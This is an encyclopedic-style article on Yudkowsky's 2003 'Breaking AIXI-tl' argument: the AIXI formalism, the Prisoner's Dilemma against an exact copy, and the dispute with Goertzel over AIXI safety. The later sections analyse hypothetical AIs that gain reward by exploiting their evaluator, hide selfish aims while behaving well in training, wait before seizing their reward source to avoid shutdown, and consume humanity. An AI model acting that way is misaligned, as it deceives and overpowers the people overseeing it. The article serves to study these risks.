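# Yudkowsky's 2003 "Breaking AIXI-tl" argument and the debate that followed

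## AIXI, AIXI-tl and the AGI mailing list before the argument (2000 to January 2003)

AIXI is a mathematical definition of an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter published in 2000. The agent starts out knowing nothing about its environment. It acts, receives observations and rewards, and chooses its actions to collect as much reward as possible. No computer can run AIXI, so Hutter also designed AIXI-tl, which a computer could run in principle and which should do at least as well as any agent limited to computing time t and program length l. In early 2003 Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist, argued on a mailing list that AIXI-tl would collect less reward than a human if each had to play against an exact copy of itself. He also argued, from different premises, that an AIXI trained by reward would kill everyone.

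### The list and its members

The debate took place on the AGI list, an email forum for people who wanted to build a general-purpose AI or discuss how one would work. The term "artificial general intelligence" was then new. Around 2002 Ben Goertzel, a mathematician turned AI entrepreneur, was editing a book on such projects under the working title "Real AI". He thought the title too provocative and asked friends for a better one, and Shane Legg came up with the phrase, as Goertzel recalled in an interview with Muehlhauser (2013), *Ben Goertzel on AGI as a Field*. Legg had earlier worked for him, according to Goertzel in *Who coined the term “AGI”?*. Goertzel also recalled starting the list in 2004, but that is too late, since Hutter's web page for *Towards a Universal Theory of Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Probability* (2000) links to discussions there from 2002 and 2003.

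In a recruiting message, *New Novamente team members sought*, Goertzel (2002) described Novamente, the system he was building, as a "seed AI", meaning software that could improve itself and so become much more capable very quickly. He had an unpublished 300-page manuscript describing the design. Yudkowsky, a Research Fellow at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, told a correspondent in *Re: The nature of academia* (Yudkowsky, 2002) that he too had a chapter in the planned book.

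Hutter worked at IDSIA, an AI research institute near Lugano in Switzerland. His 62-page report of April 2000, *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity*, already contained both AIXI and AIXI-tl. Hutter (2003), *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, is a longer and gentler account. Its title page is dated 17 January 2003, and in it Hutter thanks Legg for proofreading. He later published it as a chapter in Goertzel's 2007 book, and the version now in circulation cites some work from after 2003. Hutter also hired Legg in 2003 as a doctoral student to investigate AIXI, as he notes on *Marcus' Artificial Intelligence Page*. So the people in this debate mostly knew one another's work, and several of them later contributed to Goertzel's book.

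### How AIXI chooses an action

In each cycle $k$, Hutter's agent outputs an action $a_k$, and its environment returns a percept $e_k$ consisting of an observation and a reward $r_k$. If the agent knew how the environment worked, it could look ahead through every possible course of events and choose the action with the highest expected total reward. Hutter regarded that part as standard decision theory. The problem is hard because the agent does not know how the environment works.

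For this he borrowed an idea that Ray Solomonoff had developed in the 1960s for predicting sequences of symbols. Solomonoff treated every computer program as a hypothesis about where the symbols come from and gave a program of length $n$ bits the weight $2^{-n}$, a weighting called the universal prior. A 10-bit program gets a weight of 1/1,024 and a 20-bit program about one millionth, so simpler explanations start with much more weight, though every computable explanation starts with some. Solomonoff proved that predictions made this way converge on the true probabilities whenever those are computable. His method covered only prediction, and according to Legg's *Machine Super Intelligence* (2008), Hutter extended it in the late 1990s to agents whose actions change what they see next.

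In cycle $k$, AIXI takes the action

$$a_k = \arg\max_{a_k}\sum_{e_k}\max_{a_{k+1}}\sum_{e_{k+1}}\cdots\max_{a_m}\sum_{e_m}\,(r_k+\cdots+r_m)\sum_{q\,:\,q(a_{1:m})=e_{1:m}}2^{-\ell(q)}$$

This formula is easiest to read from the right. Each $q$ is a program that might be the environment, and $\ell(q)$ is its length in bits. The last sum adds up the weights of all programs that would produce the percepts $e_1$ to $e_m$ in response to the actions $a_1$ to $a_m$. Some of those percepts have already occurred, so any program that gets one of them wrong drops out of the sum. The bracket is the total reward from the present cycle to cycle $m$. The sums over percepts average over the environment's possible responses, and each "max" selects the agent's best action given everything it will have seen by that point. The "max" and sum operators alternate because actions and percepts do. AIXI performs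 the first action of the best plan, reads the resulting percept, and repeats the calculation.

The last cycle, $m$, is the horizon. A near horizon makes the agent take whatever reward it can get soon, and a distant one lets it give up reward now for more later. Hutter considered the horizon the only significant arbitrary choice in the model.

Hutter models the agent and the environment as two separate machines, which became important in the later debate. They share a tape for actions and a tape for percepts, and neither can read the other's working memory. An environment program $q$ therefore receives only the agent's actions. When AIXI compares two actions, it holds each $q$ fixed and changes only the symbols on the action tape. The hypotheses don't include the computation that produces the choice, and they couldn't include all of it, because AIXI is uncomputable and every $q$ is a program.

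AIXI achieves less than the word "optimal" suggests, as Hutter acknowledged. He described two environments in which the first action determines all later rewards. In one, action 1 leads to a reward of 1 in every later cycle and action 0 leads to no reward ever; in the other, the two actions are swapped. Any agent that does not know which environment it is in, including AIXI, will fail completely in one of them. Hutter instead proved that AIXI is Pareto optimal, meaning that no other policy does at least as well in every environment and better in at least one. This later turned out to be a weak distinction, because *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) proves that every policy is Pareto optimal in the class of all computable environments. The paper also shows that AIXI can score close to the minimum on a standard measure of intelligence under a different choice of the reference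 machine that determines program lengths. These later results were not known in 2003, when list members could reasonably treat AIXI as the upper limit on what any reward-seeking agent could achieve.

### From AIXI to AIXI-tl

AIXI considers infinitely many programs, and there is no general method for determining whether a program that has not yet produced an output ever will. A computer can produce a series of guesses that eventually settles on AIXI's action, but no one can ever be sure that it has settled.

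The obvious way to make AIXI computable is to keep its formula but sum only over environment programs of at most $l$ bits that run in at most $t$ steps. Hutter examined such an agent and set it aside. It is not AIXI-tl, though people often describe AIXI-tl this way. The agent still has to search through every sequence of actions and percepts up to the horizon, and Hutter could show only that it beats other agents that search by brute force. In chess, a brute-force player is very poor within a reasonable time limit. He also pointed out that in strategic games the environment is another player, whose moves may take a lot of computation to predict. Legg later remarked on the confusion about AIXI even within the AGI community, and blamed it partly on how hard the existing expositions were for non-mathematicians.

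AIXI-tl limits the length and computation time of candidate policies, which are programs that decide what to do. *A Theory of Universal Artificial Intelligence based on Algorithmic Complexity* already contained the idea, which Hutter called a "best vote" algorithm. The algorithm runs every program of at most $l$ bits, gives each one $t$ steps per cycle, and follows the best suggestion.

The best suggestion comes from the policy with the highest expected reward under the universal prior, but that reward cannot be computed. Hutter therefore had each candidate program output an action and a rating $w$ of its own expected reward in every cycle. A bad program could then be selected by printing an enormous rating, so he admitted only programs with a formal proof that their rating never exceeds their true expected reward, in any cycle and after any history. A program that always rates itself zero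 passes, since rewards are never negative. A more useful program adds up the contributions to its expected reward that it finds within a fixed number of steps and prints the total, which approaches the true value from below as the number of steps grows. With more time, the best such ratings come arbitrarily close to AIXI's own value.

The whole algorithm, as Hutter gives it, runs as follows.

1. Write out every string of $l_P$ bits, where $l_P$ is a third limit, on the length of proofs. Keep the strings that are valid proofs that some program never overrates itself, and collect those programs.
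2. Throw away the programs longer than $l$ bits.
3. In each cycle, run all the remaining programs on the actual history of actions and percepts. If a program has not answered after $t$ steps, stop it and set its rating to zero.
4. Take the action suggested by the program with the highest rating, read the next percept, and go back to step 3.

A different program can win each cycle, so each candidate must be able to continue from a situation that other candidates created. Hutter listed this as a possible weakness and compared it to taking over someone else's chess game halfway through.

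The optimality theorem covers any program $p$ that has at most $l$ bits, answers within $t$ steps per cycle, and for which there is a proof no longer than $l_P$ that it never overrates itself. After every possible history, AIXI-tl's rating of itself is at least as high as $p$'s. Hutter calls AIXI-tl "effectively more or equally intelligent" than $p$, and "effectively" is an important qualifier because the theorem compares these self-ratings.

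The theorem compares ratings, and a rating is only a guaranteed minimum. Suppose one candidate's action has an expected reward of 0.9, but the highest rating the candidate can output with a proof is 0.3. Another candidate's action has an expected reward of 0.5 and a rating of 0.4. AIXI-tl follows the second candidate and loses 0.4 of expected reward. Hutter acknowledged that AIXI-tl is superior only to programs that can justify their actions. He doubted that, beyond a certain level of complexity, a program could choose actions well without any justification, but he allowed that the justification might not translate into a usable rating. The theorem also doesn't cover a program whose ratings are sound but have no short enough proof.

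The definitions limit the theorem in two further ways. The ratings are based on expected reward averaged over all computable environments, weighted by the universal prior, so the theorem does not guarantee that AIXI-tl will receive more reward than $p$ in any particular environment. The theorem also compares the two programs in the same position, after the same history, so it does not cover a contest in which each faces a different opponent, which is how Yudkowsky would set up his challenge.

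AIXI-tl can also consider environments that exceed these bounds. Its ratings refer to the full universal prior, which includes environments far longer than $l$ and far slower than $t$. A candidate may reason about such an environment as long as the reasoning itself fits into $l$ bits and $t$ steps.

### What AIXI-tl costs to run

There are about $2^l$ programs of up to $l$ bits, and each may run for up to $t$ steps, so AIXI-tl needs on the order of $t \cdot 2^l$ steps per cycle. A hundred bits is less than thirteen characters of ordinary text, too little for any interesting program, but $l = 100$ already allows about 1.27 × 10^30 programs. If each took a millionth of a second, running them one after another would take about 40 quadrillion years per action. AIXI-tl must also search for proofs before its first action. For proofs of up to $l_P$ bits, this takes time on the order of $l_P^2 \cdot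 2^{l_P}$, which is normally much longer because a proof about a program is longer than the program.

AIXI-tl is therefore not tl-bounded. Its code is short, since its length grows only with the logarithm of the three limits, but it exceeds the time limit by that factor of $2^l$. It is not one of the agents that it matches under the theorem, and no candidate inside it has time to run a full copy of it. Hutter thought a direct implementation was possible at best for toy problems, but he claimed to have reduced AI to "(mere) computational questions".

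### Goertzel's explanation to the list

Goertzel had made much the same point to the AGI list in early November 2002. He had written that the general problem of intelligence is unsolvable without infinite computing power, and another member, James Rogers, asked what infinite computing power had to do with it. Goertzel replied by citing Hutter's work, which applies if intelligence means maximizing some quantity while interacting with a changing environment. His own definition, the ability to achieve complex goals in complex environments, fits that description. He said that AIXI is a program that achieves intelligence in this sense, given unlimited resources, and that AIXI-tl matches any program up to a given length, apart from constant factors.

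He summarized AIXI-tl as searching all programs of a given length, evaluating each one and running the best. This omits the ratings and the proofs, but correctly applies the length limit to the programs that act. He also sketched a simpler related system with a data store, a main program and a "metaprogram". The metaprogram records everything the system has seen, looks for the program with the highest expected score on those records, and installs it as the new main program.

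Goertzel concluded that if intelligence is defined as maximization, building AGI is basically a problem of saving time and memory. He thought this made Hutter's work highly significant, but of little use to someone like himself who had to build a system on real machines, because the "constant factors" include the computation needed to try every other program first. He called the work "more exciting theoretically than pragmatically", a phrase that Hutter later kept on his website in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)*. Another member replied that the exponent could in practice be small enough for human-level AGI on ordinary chips, but offered only a personal estimate in support.

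Before Yudkowsky's challenge, the complaint on the list about AIXI-tl was that it needed too much computation. Goertzel did not question that, given enough computing power, it would match any program of the permitted size.

### The Prisoner's Dilemma and Hofstadter's argument

Yudkowsky's challenge starts from the Prisoner's Dilemma, a game that Merrill Flood and Melvin Dresher devised at the RAND Corporation in 1950. Two players choose, without communicating, whether to cooperate or defect. *The Prisoner's Dilemma, Computer Tournaments and the Evolution of Cooperation* (Hofstadter, 1983) used these payoffs, with player A's points first.

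| | B cooperates | B defects |
|---|---|---|
| **A cooperates** | 3, 3 | 0, 5 |
| **A defects** | 5, 0 | 1, 1 |

Defecting earns 5 points instead of 3 against a cooperator, and 1 instead of 0 against a defector. Each player therefore does better by defecting whatever the other does, but two players who both follow this reasoning get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

When the same players meet repeatedly, cooperating can be in a player's interest because defecting now may bring retaliation later. The political scientist Robert Axelrod showed this with a tournament in which computer programs played 200 rounds against one another and against clones of themselves. The winner was a very simple program that cooperates first and then copies the other player's last move. In a single round, retaliation is impossible, and the standard conclusion is to defect.

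Hofstadter refused to accept that conclusion. He wrote to twenty friends and asked each for one letter, C or D, which would be their move against all nineteen others. Points were paid in dollars, so each would get $57 if everyone cooperated and $19 if everyone defected. They were not to consult one another. He argued that they all faced the same problem and had only reason to solve it with. If the answer can be found by reason, it is the same for everyone, just as two schoolchildren in different states who divide 507 by 13 will both get 39. The only possible outcomes are then all C or all D, and a rational player cooperates because he prefers $57 to $19.

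He insisted that this does not involve one player influencing another. It works even if the other answers are already in sealed envelopes. A child who corrects a mistake in the division learns what the others probably wrote without changing their answers.

Most of his friends were unpersuaded. Of the first seven replies he reported, five were defections, and one of the two cooperators had flipped a coin. Axelrod defected without hesitation. Sidney Nagel, who lost sleep over the question, gave the main objection: "what I do isn't going to affect what anybody else does". Defecting pays more if the other players' moves are fixed.

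The replies also undermine Hofstadter's premise, at least for his friends, who plainly did not all reason alike. But two copies of one deterministic program that receive the same input must make the same move, whether or not reason is universal, so payoffs of 5 and 0 are no longer possible. Nagel's objection still applies, since neither copy causes the other's move. The dispute is then over whether a player may consider, when choosing, that the two moves will match.

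## Yudkowsky's challenge: AIXI-tl against its own copy (early 2003)

In early 2003 Yudkowsky told the AGI list that he knew of a task at which a human would beat AIXI-tl, and he described it in a post titled "Breaking AIXI-tl". A human upload (a human mind running as a computer program) plays the Prisoner's Dilemma against an exact copy of itself, and AIXI-tl does the same against an exact copy of AIXI-tl. The contestant that collects more reward wins, and Yudkowsky expected the upload to win.

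### The terms of the challenge

Yudkowsky had promised the list an "intuitively fair, physically realizable challenge" with important real-world analogues. A human had to be able to solve it by rational reasoning that AIXI-tl lacks. Only reward would count, which kept the challenge separate from his other dispute with Goertzel, over whether such an AI would be good for humanity.

These terms explain the odd choice of contestants. The human has to be an upload because nobody can make an exact copy of an ordinary human. Yudkowsky chose AIXI-tl over AIXI because no computer can run AIXI, so no physical contest could include two of them. AIXI-tl still needs what Yudkowsky later called an "unphysically large finite computer", so the contest is realizable only in the sense that it takes a finite amount of computation.

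The claim that the game is fair is easier to defend, because the points depend only on the moves. An AIXI-tl that cooperated with its copy would earn exactly what a cooperating upload earns. An unfair game would be trivial to invent, such as one that takes points away from any player whose code is AIXI-tl.

### Legg's guess

Before seeing the task, Legg guessed that the agent would have to judge whether each of a series of mathematical statements was true, and would be rewarded for each correct answer. Some of the statements would be like the one in Gödel's theorem. Kurt Gödel had shown in 1931 how to construct, for any consistent formal system that includes basic arithmetic, a true statement that the system cannot prove. The physicist Roger Penrose later used this result to argue that human mathematicians can see truths that no computer program can reach. Legg suspected that his guess was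 "too Penrose like", and Yudkowsky confirmed that he had something else in mind.

Yudkowsky thought AIXI-tl would win Legg's contest easily. He wrote that Gödel's theorem shows only that *if* a system such as the *Principia Mathematica* is consistent, its Gödel statement is true and the system cannot prove it. The *Principia* can itself prove that conditional. People believe the system is consistent because they haven't found a contradiction yet, and AIXI-tl can learn from experience in the same way.

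He expected AIXI-tl to settle on something like the *Principia* after the first few theorems. Once it lost reward for misjudging a Gödel statement, it would adopt a more complex system, and it would eventually work out the examiner's marking procedure. Humans would probably do worse. Someone who had been rewarded each time he recognized such a statement and called it true might also call one about himself true. For example, if Legg declares the statement "Legg will never declare this statement true" to be true, he makes it false.

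Yudkowsky thought AIXI-tl would fail at a kind of problem that concerns how an agent chooses between actions. He did not claim that humans have a special insight into mathematics, and he had a high opinion of AIXI-tl's ability to learn from rewards.

### The argument step by step

Yudkowsky's replies on the list, his post of May 2003 and later summaries of his view support the following reconstruction.

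1. The upload and its copy are the same deterministic program with the same input, so they will make the same move.
2. The upload knows this. It does not have to simulate its copy, because the general fact is enough.
3. Only two outcomes are possible: both cooperate or both defect. The upload prefers 3 points to 1, so it cooperates, and its copy does too.
4. AIXI-tl's opponent is another AIXI-tl, which is not tl-bounded. No candidate policy inside AIXI-tl has time to simulate it.
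5. AIXI-tl also has no way to represent "a copy of me", because its hypotheses leave out the computation that is making the present choice.
6. AIXI-tl therefore holds the other player's move fixed while it compares its own two moves, and it defects.
7. Its copy does the same, and each earns 1 point.

The arithmetic behind steps 3 and 6 uses Hofstadter's payoffs. Suppose the other player's move is already fixed and is cooperative with probability $p$. Cooperating then earns $3p$ on average, and defecting earns $5p + (1-p) = 1 + 4p$. Defecting is better by

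$$(1+4p) - 3p = 1 + p,$$

which is at least 1 point whatever $p$ is. If the two moves must match, cooperating earns 3 and defecting earns 1. Over 100 rounds, an upload that always cooperates with its copy collects 300 points, and an AIXI-tl that always defects collects 100.

Step 4 matters less to the argument than it seems to. The upload can't simulate its copy either, since a mind that had to run a complete simulation of itself before each decision would never decide anything. It wins because it can use the fact that the two programs are the same. The difference between the contestants is in step 5, which applies to AIXI as much as to AIXI-tl.

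Step 4 also depends on how AIXI-tl is defined. Yudkowsky's later definition limits the length and running time of hypotheses, which excludes the copy because it is too slow. Hutter applied the limits to policies, so a candidate policy may still reason about the copy's program without running it.

Later summaries of Yudkowsky's criticism focus on step 5. On the wiki of LessWrong, a forum on rationality and AI that Yudkowsky founded in 2009, *The Problem with AIXI* calls the separation between the agent and its hypothetical environments a "Cartesian barrier". A real AIXI-tl would be a physical object inside the world it was trying to learn about, and physical objects can be duplicated. Despite this criticism, the longer essay of the same name ranks Hutter's AIXI among the most productive pieces of exploratory AI engineering of recent years.

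The human side of the contest has a weakness too. Steps 2 and 3 assume an upload who reasons as Hofstadter did, but of the friends whose answers Hofstadter reported first, most had defected. Those friends were not copies of one another, and some might have cooperated with an exact duplicate. Still, an upload convinced that the other player's move is a fixed fact would defect against its copy and finish with 100 points, the same as a defecting AIXI-tl. The challenge, however, requires only that some human would do better.

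### "Golden correlations"

Yudkowsky told Goertzel that humans can easily solve a certain class of physically realizable problems for maximum reward, but that AIXI, as far as Yudkowsky could tell, cannot solve them even in principle. Goertzel replied, "I don't see this, nor do I believe it". He also said that he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI or AIXI-tl and had no time to do so that week.

Yudkowsky answered that on reading Hutter's formalism he had instantly concluded that "AIXI's decision process can't handle Golden correlations". He did not explain the term to Goertzel, and said he had explained it to only two other people. He presented the clone challenge as one example of such problems, chosen because the others were much harder to describe. Goertzel could check the example and take it as evidence of an underlying theory, which is a reasonable way to build trust in an expert, but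 only if the example holds up.

He was more forthcoming with Wei Dai, a cryptographer on the list. Yudkowsky had called the challenge important because he suspected that superrationality, a style of reasoning named by Hofstadter, is much more common among transhumans (minds beyond the human level) than among people. Dai pointed out that game theorists do not generally accept superrationality as a decision principle, and asked whether Yudkowsky knew otherwise.

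Yudkowsky replied that Dai had already stated the structure behind it. Under Dai's rule, an agent judges an action by averaging its utility over all possible states of the world, weighting each state by its probability *if the agent takes that action*, so the weights can change with the action. For a player facing an exact copy of himself, the state in which both cooperate has probability 1 if he cooperates and 0 if he defects.

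Yudkowsky called his own version the Golden Law, by analogy with the Golden Rule. One half of it is the factual claim that identical or similar decision processes produce identical or correlated outputs, however far apart they are. This is presumably what he meant by a Golden correlation. The other half is the advice that an agent should choose as if it were deciding the output of the mathematical pattern its decision process follows, wherever that pattern occurs, and not just the output of one physical machine. A player who follows this advice will cooperate with his copy even if he cares only about his own points.

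He allowed for players who are similar but not identical, and said their moves would be imperfectly correlated. Under Dai's rule, if the other player's move matches one's own with probability $c$, cooperating earns $3c$ and defecting earns $5(1-c) + c = 5 - 4c$. Cooperating is better only when $c$ is above 5/7, or about 71 percent, so a slight resemblance between the players is not enough.

Dai's doubt about game theorists came up again in May 2003 on another mailing list. Hal Finney, a computer scientist, wrote that as far as he knew, the consensus was still that cooperating is irrational, even though it earns more. He compared this to Newcomb's problem, in which a reliable predictor puts a large sum in a closed box only if it expects the player to leave behind a second box containing a small sum. Taking both boxes always adds the small sum to whatever is in the closed box, yet players who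 take only the closed box end up richer.

In his reply of 20 May, Yudkowsky referred readers to the discussion on the AGI list and said that he disagreed with game theorists about what rationality is. He thought the Golden Law solved Newcomb's problem easily, and that game theory "has not caught up with this yet". Finney's point affects whether losing the clone challenge would reveal a defect in AIXI-tl's reasoning, but not who wins, because Yudkowsky had made reward the only criterion. Someone who shares the view Finney described can accept every number above and say that the game rewards irrational players.

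### Does the challenge contradict Hutter's theorem?

The answers in this part and the next two follow from Hutter's definitions, except where they mention Yudkowsky's posts.

An upload of the permitted size that earns three times as much as AIXI-tl does not contradict Hutter's theorem, because the theorem compares programs in the same position, and here each contestant faces a different opponent. The result would look like a counterexample if AIXI-tl matched every program up to a given length without qualification, as the summary in *AGI Mail-archiv (excerpt on AIXI)* says.

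If AIXI-tl secretly replaced one of the two uploads, the other upload would still cooperate, and AIXI-tl would earn 5 points by defecting where the upload had earned 3. An upload that replaced one of two defecting AIXI-tls could earn 1 point at most. AIXI-tl therefore does at least as well as the upload would against either opponent. It scores lower in the challenge because it faces its own copy, so its way of choosing also determines how its opponent plays.

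The theorem probably doesn't cover the upload, because it requires a proof about self-ratings that human minds lack. So when Yudkowsky told Legg that AIXI-tl would do at least as well on Gödel statements as any tl-bounded human, he was claiming more for AIXI-tl than the theorem proves. His replies suggest that he accepted Hutter's result for contests in which both players face the same problem.

### Could AIXI-tl learn to cooperate over repeated rounds?

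The score of 300 against 100 assumes that AIXI-tl defects in all 100 rounds. That assumption is doubtful, because "the other player's move equals mine" is a valid hypothesis for AIXI. An environment program receives the agent's action and then produces a percept, so it can copy the action and report it as the other player's move. Such a program is short and fast. It models the causes incorrectly, since neither player's move causes the other's, but all its predictions are correct. AIXI can therefore act on the correlation without any notion of a copy.

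An alternative to the matching rule is a program that accurately describes the opponent as another AIXI-tl. In that program, the opponent's current move depends only on earlier rounds, so it stays the same whichever move AIXI-tl is considering, and defecting looks better, at least in the last round. AIXI would thus be worse off with the more accurate hypothesis. Observations can't distinguish the two hypotheses because the players always make the same move, so the hypotheses keep the relative weights given by the universal prior, which favours the shorter program. The matching rule is almost certainly shorter, since the accurate program has to include a complete proof checker.

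AIXI-tl must still try cooperating at least once. If it has always defected, it has only ever seen the other player defect, and "the other player always defects" explains this just as well. But a test is cheap. Suppose 100 rounds remain and these are the only two hypotheses. Defecting throughout earns 100 points under either. Cooperating in the next round, and continuing only if the other player cooperates too, earns 300 points if the matching rule is true and 99 if it is false. With $m$ as the probability of the matching rule, the test is worthwhile when

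$$300m + 99(1-m) > 100,$$

that is, when $m$ is above 1/201, or about half a percent. The matching rule could be seven bits longer than its competitor and still pass. An AIXI-tl that defected for ten rounds before making the test would finish with 280 points to the upload's 300.

This calculation applies to AIXI's formula, whereas AIXI-tl follows the highest rating that comes with a proof. This difference probably doesn't hurt cooperation much, because a candidate can run the matching rule within its time limit and count the resulting reward, but it can't do so for the slow program that describes the copy. Cooperation still isn't guaranteed, and a reference machine that makes the matching rule very long could prevent the agent from ever testing it.

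Yudkowsky's answer to Legg also counts against his argument here. If AIXI-tl can work out from rewards alone how an examiner marks Gödel statements, it should also be able to discover that its moves and its copy's are always the same. Even an AIXI-tl that treated its copy as an independent player might cooperate for most of the game to avoid retaliation.

### What changes if they play once?

With a single round there is no time for a test and no later retaliation to fear, so the challenge is much harder for AIXI-tl. Everything depends on what it believes beforehand. Let $m$ again be the weight it gives to the matching rule, and suppose that under all its other hypotheses the opponent's move is fixed and cooperative with probability $p$. Cooperating is better by 2 points if the matching rule is true and worse by $1 + p$ points if it is not, so AIXI-tl should cooperate when

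$$m > \frac{1+p}{3+p}.$$

The threshold is one third if it expects a fixed opponent to defect and one half if it expects a fixed opponent to cooperate. In the 100-round game, half a percent was enough.

Fairness also becomes harder to define. The upload has a lifetime of experience and understands the sentence "your opponent is an exact copy of you". AIXI-tl starts out knowing nothing, not even the payoffs, so a fair contest would have to train it first, and that training could decide the result. After thousands of games against strangers whose moves were unrelated to its own, AIXI-tl would expect the same again and defect, but it would cooperate if it had often met opponents whose moves matched its own.

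AIXI-tl might have seen many pairs of identical machines produce identical outputs. To get there by reasoning, as the upload does, it would have to apply this rule to itself, which requires a hypothesis in which its own actions are the output of one such machine. AIXI's formula scores hypotheses on how well they predict percepts, not the agent's own actions, so it gives this hypothesis no advantage. A short program might still happen to apply the general rule to the action tape. Hutter's definitions don't settle the matter, but Yudkowsky's argument is much more convincing for a single round than for a hundred.

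### The cherry-picking objection (2011)

The challenge came up again on LessWrong in 2011, when someone asked whether Yudkowsky had ever posted his planned critique of AIXI and another user pointed to the AGI list discussion. One commenter, who admitted to not completely understanding the argument, took it to be that AIXI would defect against its mirror image because it wouldn't recognize the symmetry. The commenter objected to judging minds by "a cherry-picked selection of games". The selection also included Newcomb's problem and the hitchhiker problem, in which a driver rescues a stranded traveller only if he can tell that the traveller will pay him afterwards. The commenter argued that for every game that makes some feature of a decision theory look desirable, there are others in which the feature is useless or harmful.

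One respondent replied that it is amateurish to *neglect* the critical edge cases of a decision theory, and absurd to call the Prisoner's Dilemma cherry-picked, since the game is the standard introduction to problems of cooperation.

The objection is correct about games in general. If two players earned points only for making different moves, exact copies that follow the same deterministic program would earn nothing, even if they knew they were copies. The objection would also be serious if Yudkowsky had claimed that humans are more intelligent than AIXI-tl overall, but he had claimed only that a human earns more at some fair task, which one example is enough to establish. The reply that the Prisoner's Dilemma is a familiar game doesn't address the unusual part of the challenge, which is the exact copy. Whether agents often meet their copies is a separate question. Yudkowsky had promised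 important real-world analogues, and his reason for expecting them was a suspicion about transhumans.

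## The dispute over whether AIXI would be safe (2002 to 2024)

Yudkowsky and Goertzel also argued about what AIXI would do to people, and that argument doesn't depend on the clone challenge. Here AIXI may collect as much reward as possible, and people come to harm because it is good at getting reward.

### Dai's objection of April 2002

Concern about AIXI's safety predates the debate on the AGI list. On 24 April 2002 Hutter described his report to the everything-list, a mailing list about theories in which every possible universe exists, and invited discussion. In Hutter's model the reward comes from the environment, so the part of the environment that gives rewards has to encode what the designers want. Dai replied the next day, asking how that part could be smart enough to judge the agent's decisions. He argued that unless it is as intelligent as the agent, the agent will exploit its flaws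 and collect reward without accomplishing anything, much as drug abusers do. He added that assuming a smart enough evaluator only moves the problem elsewhere.

Dai wanted the agent to do the evaluation itself and to have goals about the state of the world instead of about its percepts. People, for example, care about what happens after they die, although they will never perceive it. He thought a theory of such an agent would be very difficult to develop, because it would have to refer to the internal states of arbitrary programs. In 2011 a LessWrong commenter, almost certainly Dai, recalled making the argument to Hutter in 2002 and getting no response.

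Dai's agent only cheats. Yudkowsky argued that such an agent would kill everyone, and that its trainers would have no warning.

### An AI that behaves well until it no longer has to

In a 2002 essay, Goertzel proposed giving an AI its values through both explicit programming and experiential teaching. Yudkowsky summarized this approach on the AGI list in early 2003 as one in which the programmers raise a young AI, reinforce the right behaviour, and learn about AI morality as they go, so they need no elaborate theory in advance. Goertzel replied that this was almost a good summary but understated how uncertain he was.

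Yudkowsky objected that Goertzel was relying on experience to find out *whether* he needed a theory, and that some mistakes would not show up until it was too late.

1. A programmer believes that all morality rests on rational self-interest and that an AI can improve itself at most linearly. He builds a completely selfish AI.
2. The young AI depends on him for most of its information. He tells it that cooperation serves its interests and punishes it when it doesn't cooperate. It cooperates for selfish reasons, just as he expected.
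3. To explain why selfish agents cooperate, he has to explain deception, which some forms of cooperation exist to counter. The AI now knows what deception is.
4. Past a certain level of intelligence, the AI sees that he was wrong twice. It would gain more by turning humans into computronium (matter arranged to compute) than by trading with them, and its intelligence is not growing linearly.
5. It keeps this to itself and presents him with a plausible theory of a rich economy shared by humans and AIs. It also offers to design a much better antibiotic if he lets it experiment with protein synthesis.
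6. "A year later, the solar system is pure computronium."

Yudkowsky expected this to take much less than a year, but he chose that figure because Goertzel disagreed with him about the speed of self-improvement. He called this kind of outcome a silent catastrophic failure.

Bayes's rule shows why the trainers learn so little. Let $G$ be good behaviour throughout training. Then

$$\frac{P(\text{safe}\mid G)}{P(\text{treacherous}\mid G)}=\frac{P(G\mid\text{safe})}{P(G\mid\text{treacherous})}\times\frac{P(\text{safe})}{P(\text{treacherous})}$$

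If a treacherous AI would behave as well during training as a safe one, the first fraction on the right is 1, and good behaviour doesn't change the odds, whether it lasts a week or ten years.

The weak point is the transition between steps 3 and 5, where the AI has to go from learning what deception is to deceiving its programmer successfully, without first making a clumsy attempt that he would notice. That is plausible if its intelligence grows very fast, as Yudkowsky expected, but much less plausible if it grows slowly. Whether Goertzel's experiments could have warned him therefore depended a good deal on which of the two men was right about speed.

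### AIXI as a test, and the "practice loss"

Yudkowsky complained that people could always dismiss a flaw in an informal plan. When he had tried to explain to the computer scientist Bill Hibbard why reinforcement alone would not make an AI safe, Hibbard had answered that Yudkowsky was ignoring temporal credit assignment, the problem of working out which earlier actions led to a later reward. Nobody could dismiss a flaw in AIXI by appealing to future features, because Hutter had defined it completely.

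Yudkowsky therefore asked whether Goertzel would accept a "practice loss" if he could show that Goertzel's stated strategy, practised on AIXI, would wipe out the human species, and that Goertzel had failed to spot this. Goertzel would not have to stop work on Novamente, only admit that he was not yet ready to create an AI beyond the human level. Yudkowsky said he had taken one practice loss himself and had changed his behaviour because of it.

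An example with invented numbers shows how AIXI could fail silently. Suppose AIXI has a million cycles left and earns a reward of 0.9 per cycle, out of a possible 1, for doing what its trainers want. It could instead try to seize the source of its reward. If it succeeds, it gets 1 in every remaining cycle. If it fails, the trainers shut it down and it gets nothing more. An attempt now has a 95 percent chance of success, which will rise to 99.9 percent after another 1,000 cycles of learning.

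| Plan | Expected reward |
|---|---|
| Obey throughout | 900,000 |
| Seize the reward now | 950,000 |
| Obey for 1,000 cycles, then seize it | 998,901 |

AIXI's best plan begins with 1,000 cycles of perfect behaviour. It would not need malice to follow this plan. Its horizon is so distant that even a small improvement in its chances of success is worth a long wait. But the calculation assumes AIXI has learned where its reward comes from and that its trainers can shut it down. It is doubtful that AIXI would learn about the risk of shutdown, because its hypotheses leave out its own computation. One LessWrong commenter thought AIXI might easily eat its own brain by accident. If AIXI underrated the risk of shutdown, it might attack too early and fail, which would at least give people a warning.

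Goertzel did not accept the terms. He was typing at about 90 words a minute between more urgent tasks, and had to leave within half an hour for a meeting about possible funding. He said that what he did or didn't spot about AIXI in a few spare moments meant little, because he and his team understood Novamente far more deeply and spent much of their time on it.

Yudkowsky answered that he hadn't thought very hard about AIXI either. He argued that anyone who understands a cognitive behaviour well enough to build it should see immediately whether it emerges in AIXI, so someone who can't spot the deadly structure in AIXI can't build a safe structure into Novamente. On being busy, he said that "I was feeling really tired that day" was a likely final epitaph for the human species.

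Goertzel had the stronger argument in this exchange. A practice loss would have been a useful warning that his training plan, as he described it, fails on an agent that cares only about reward. But whether Novamente would be such an agent depended on its own design, which could not be inferred from AIXI's formula.

### Goertzel's doubts and Yudkowsky's unpublished theory

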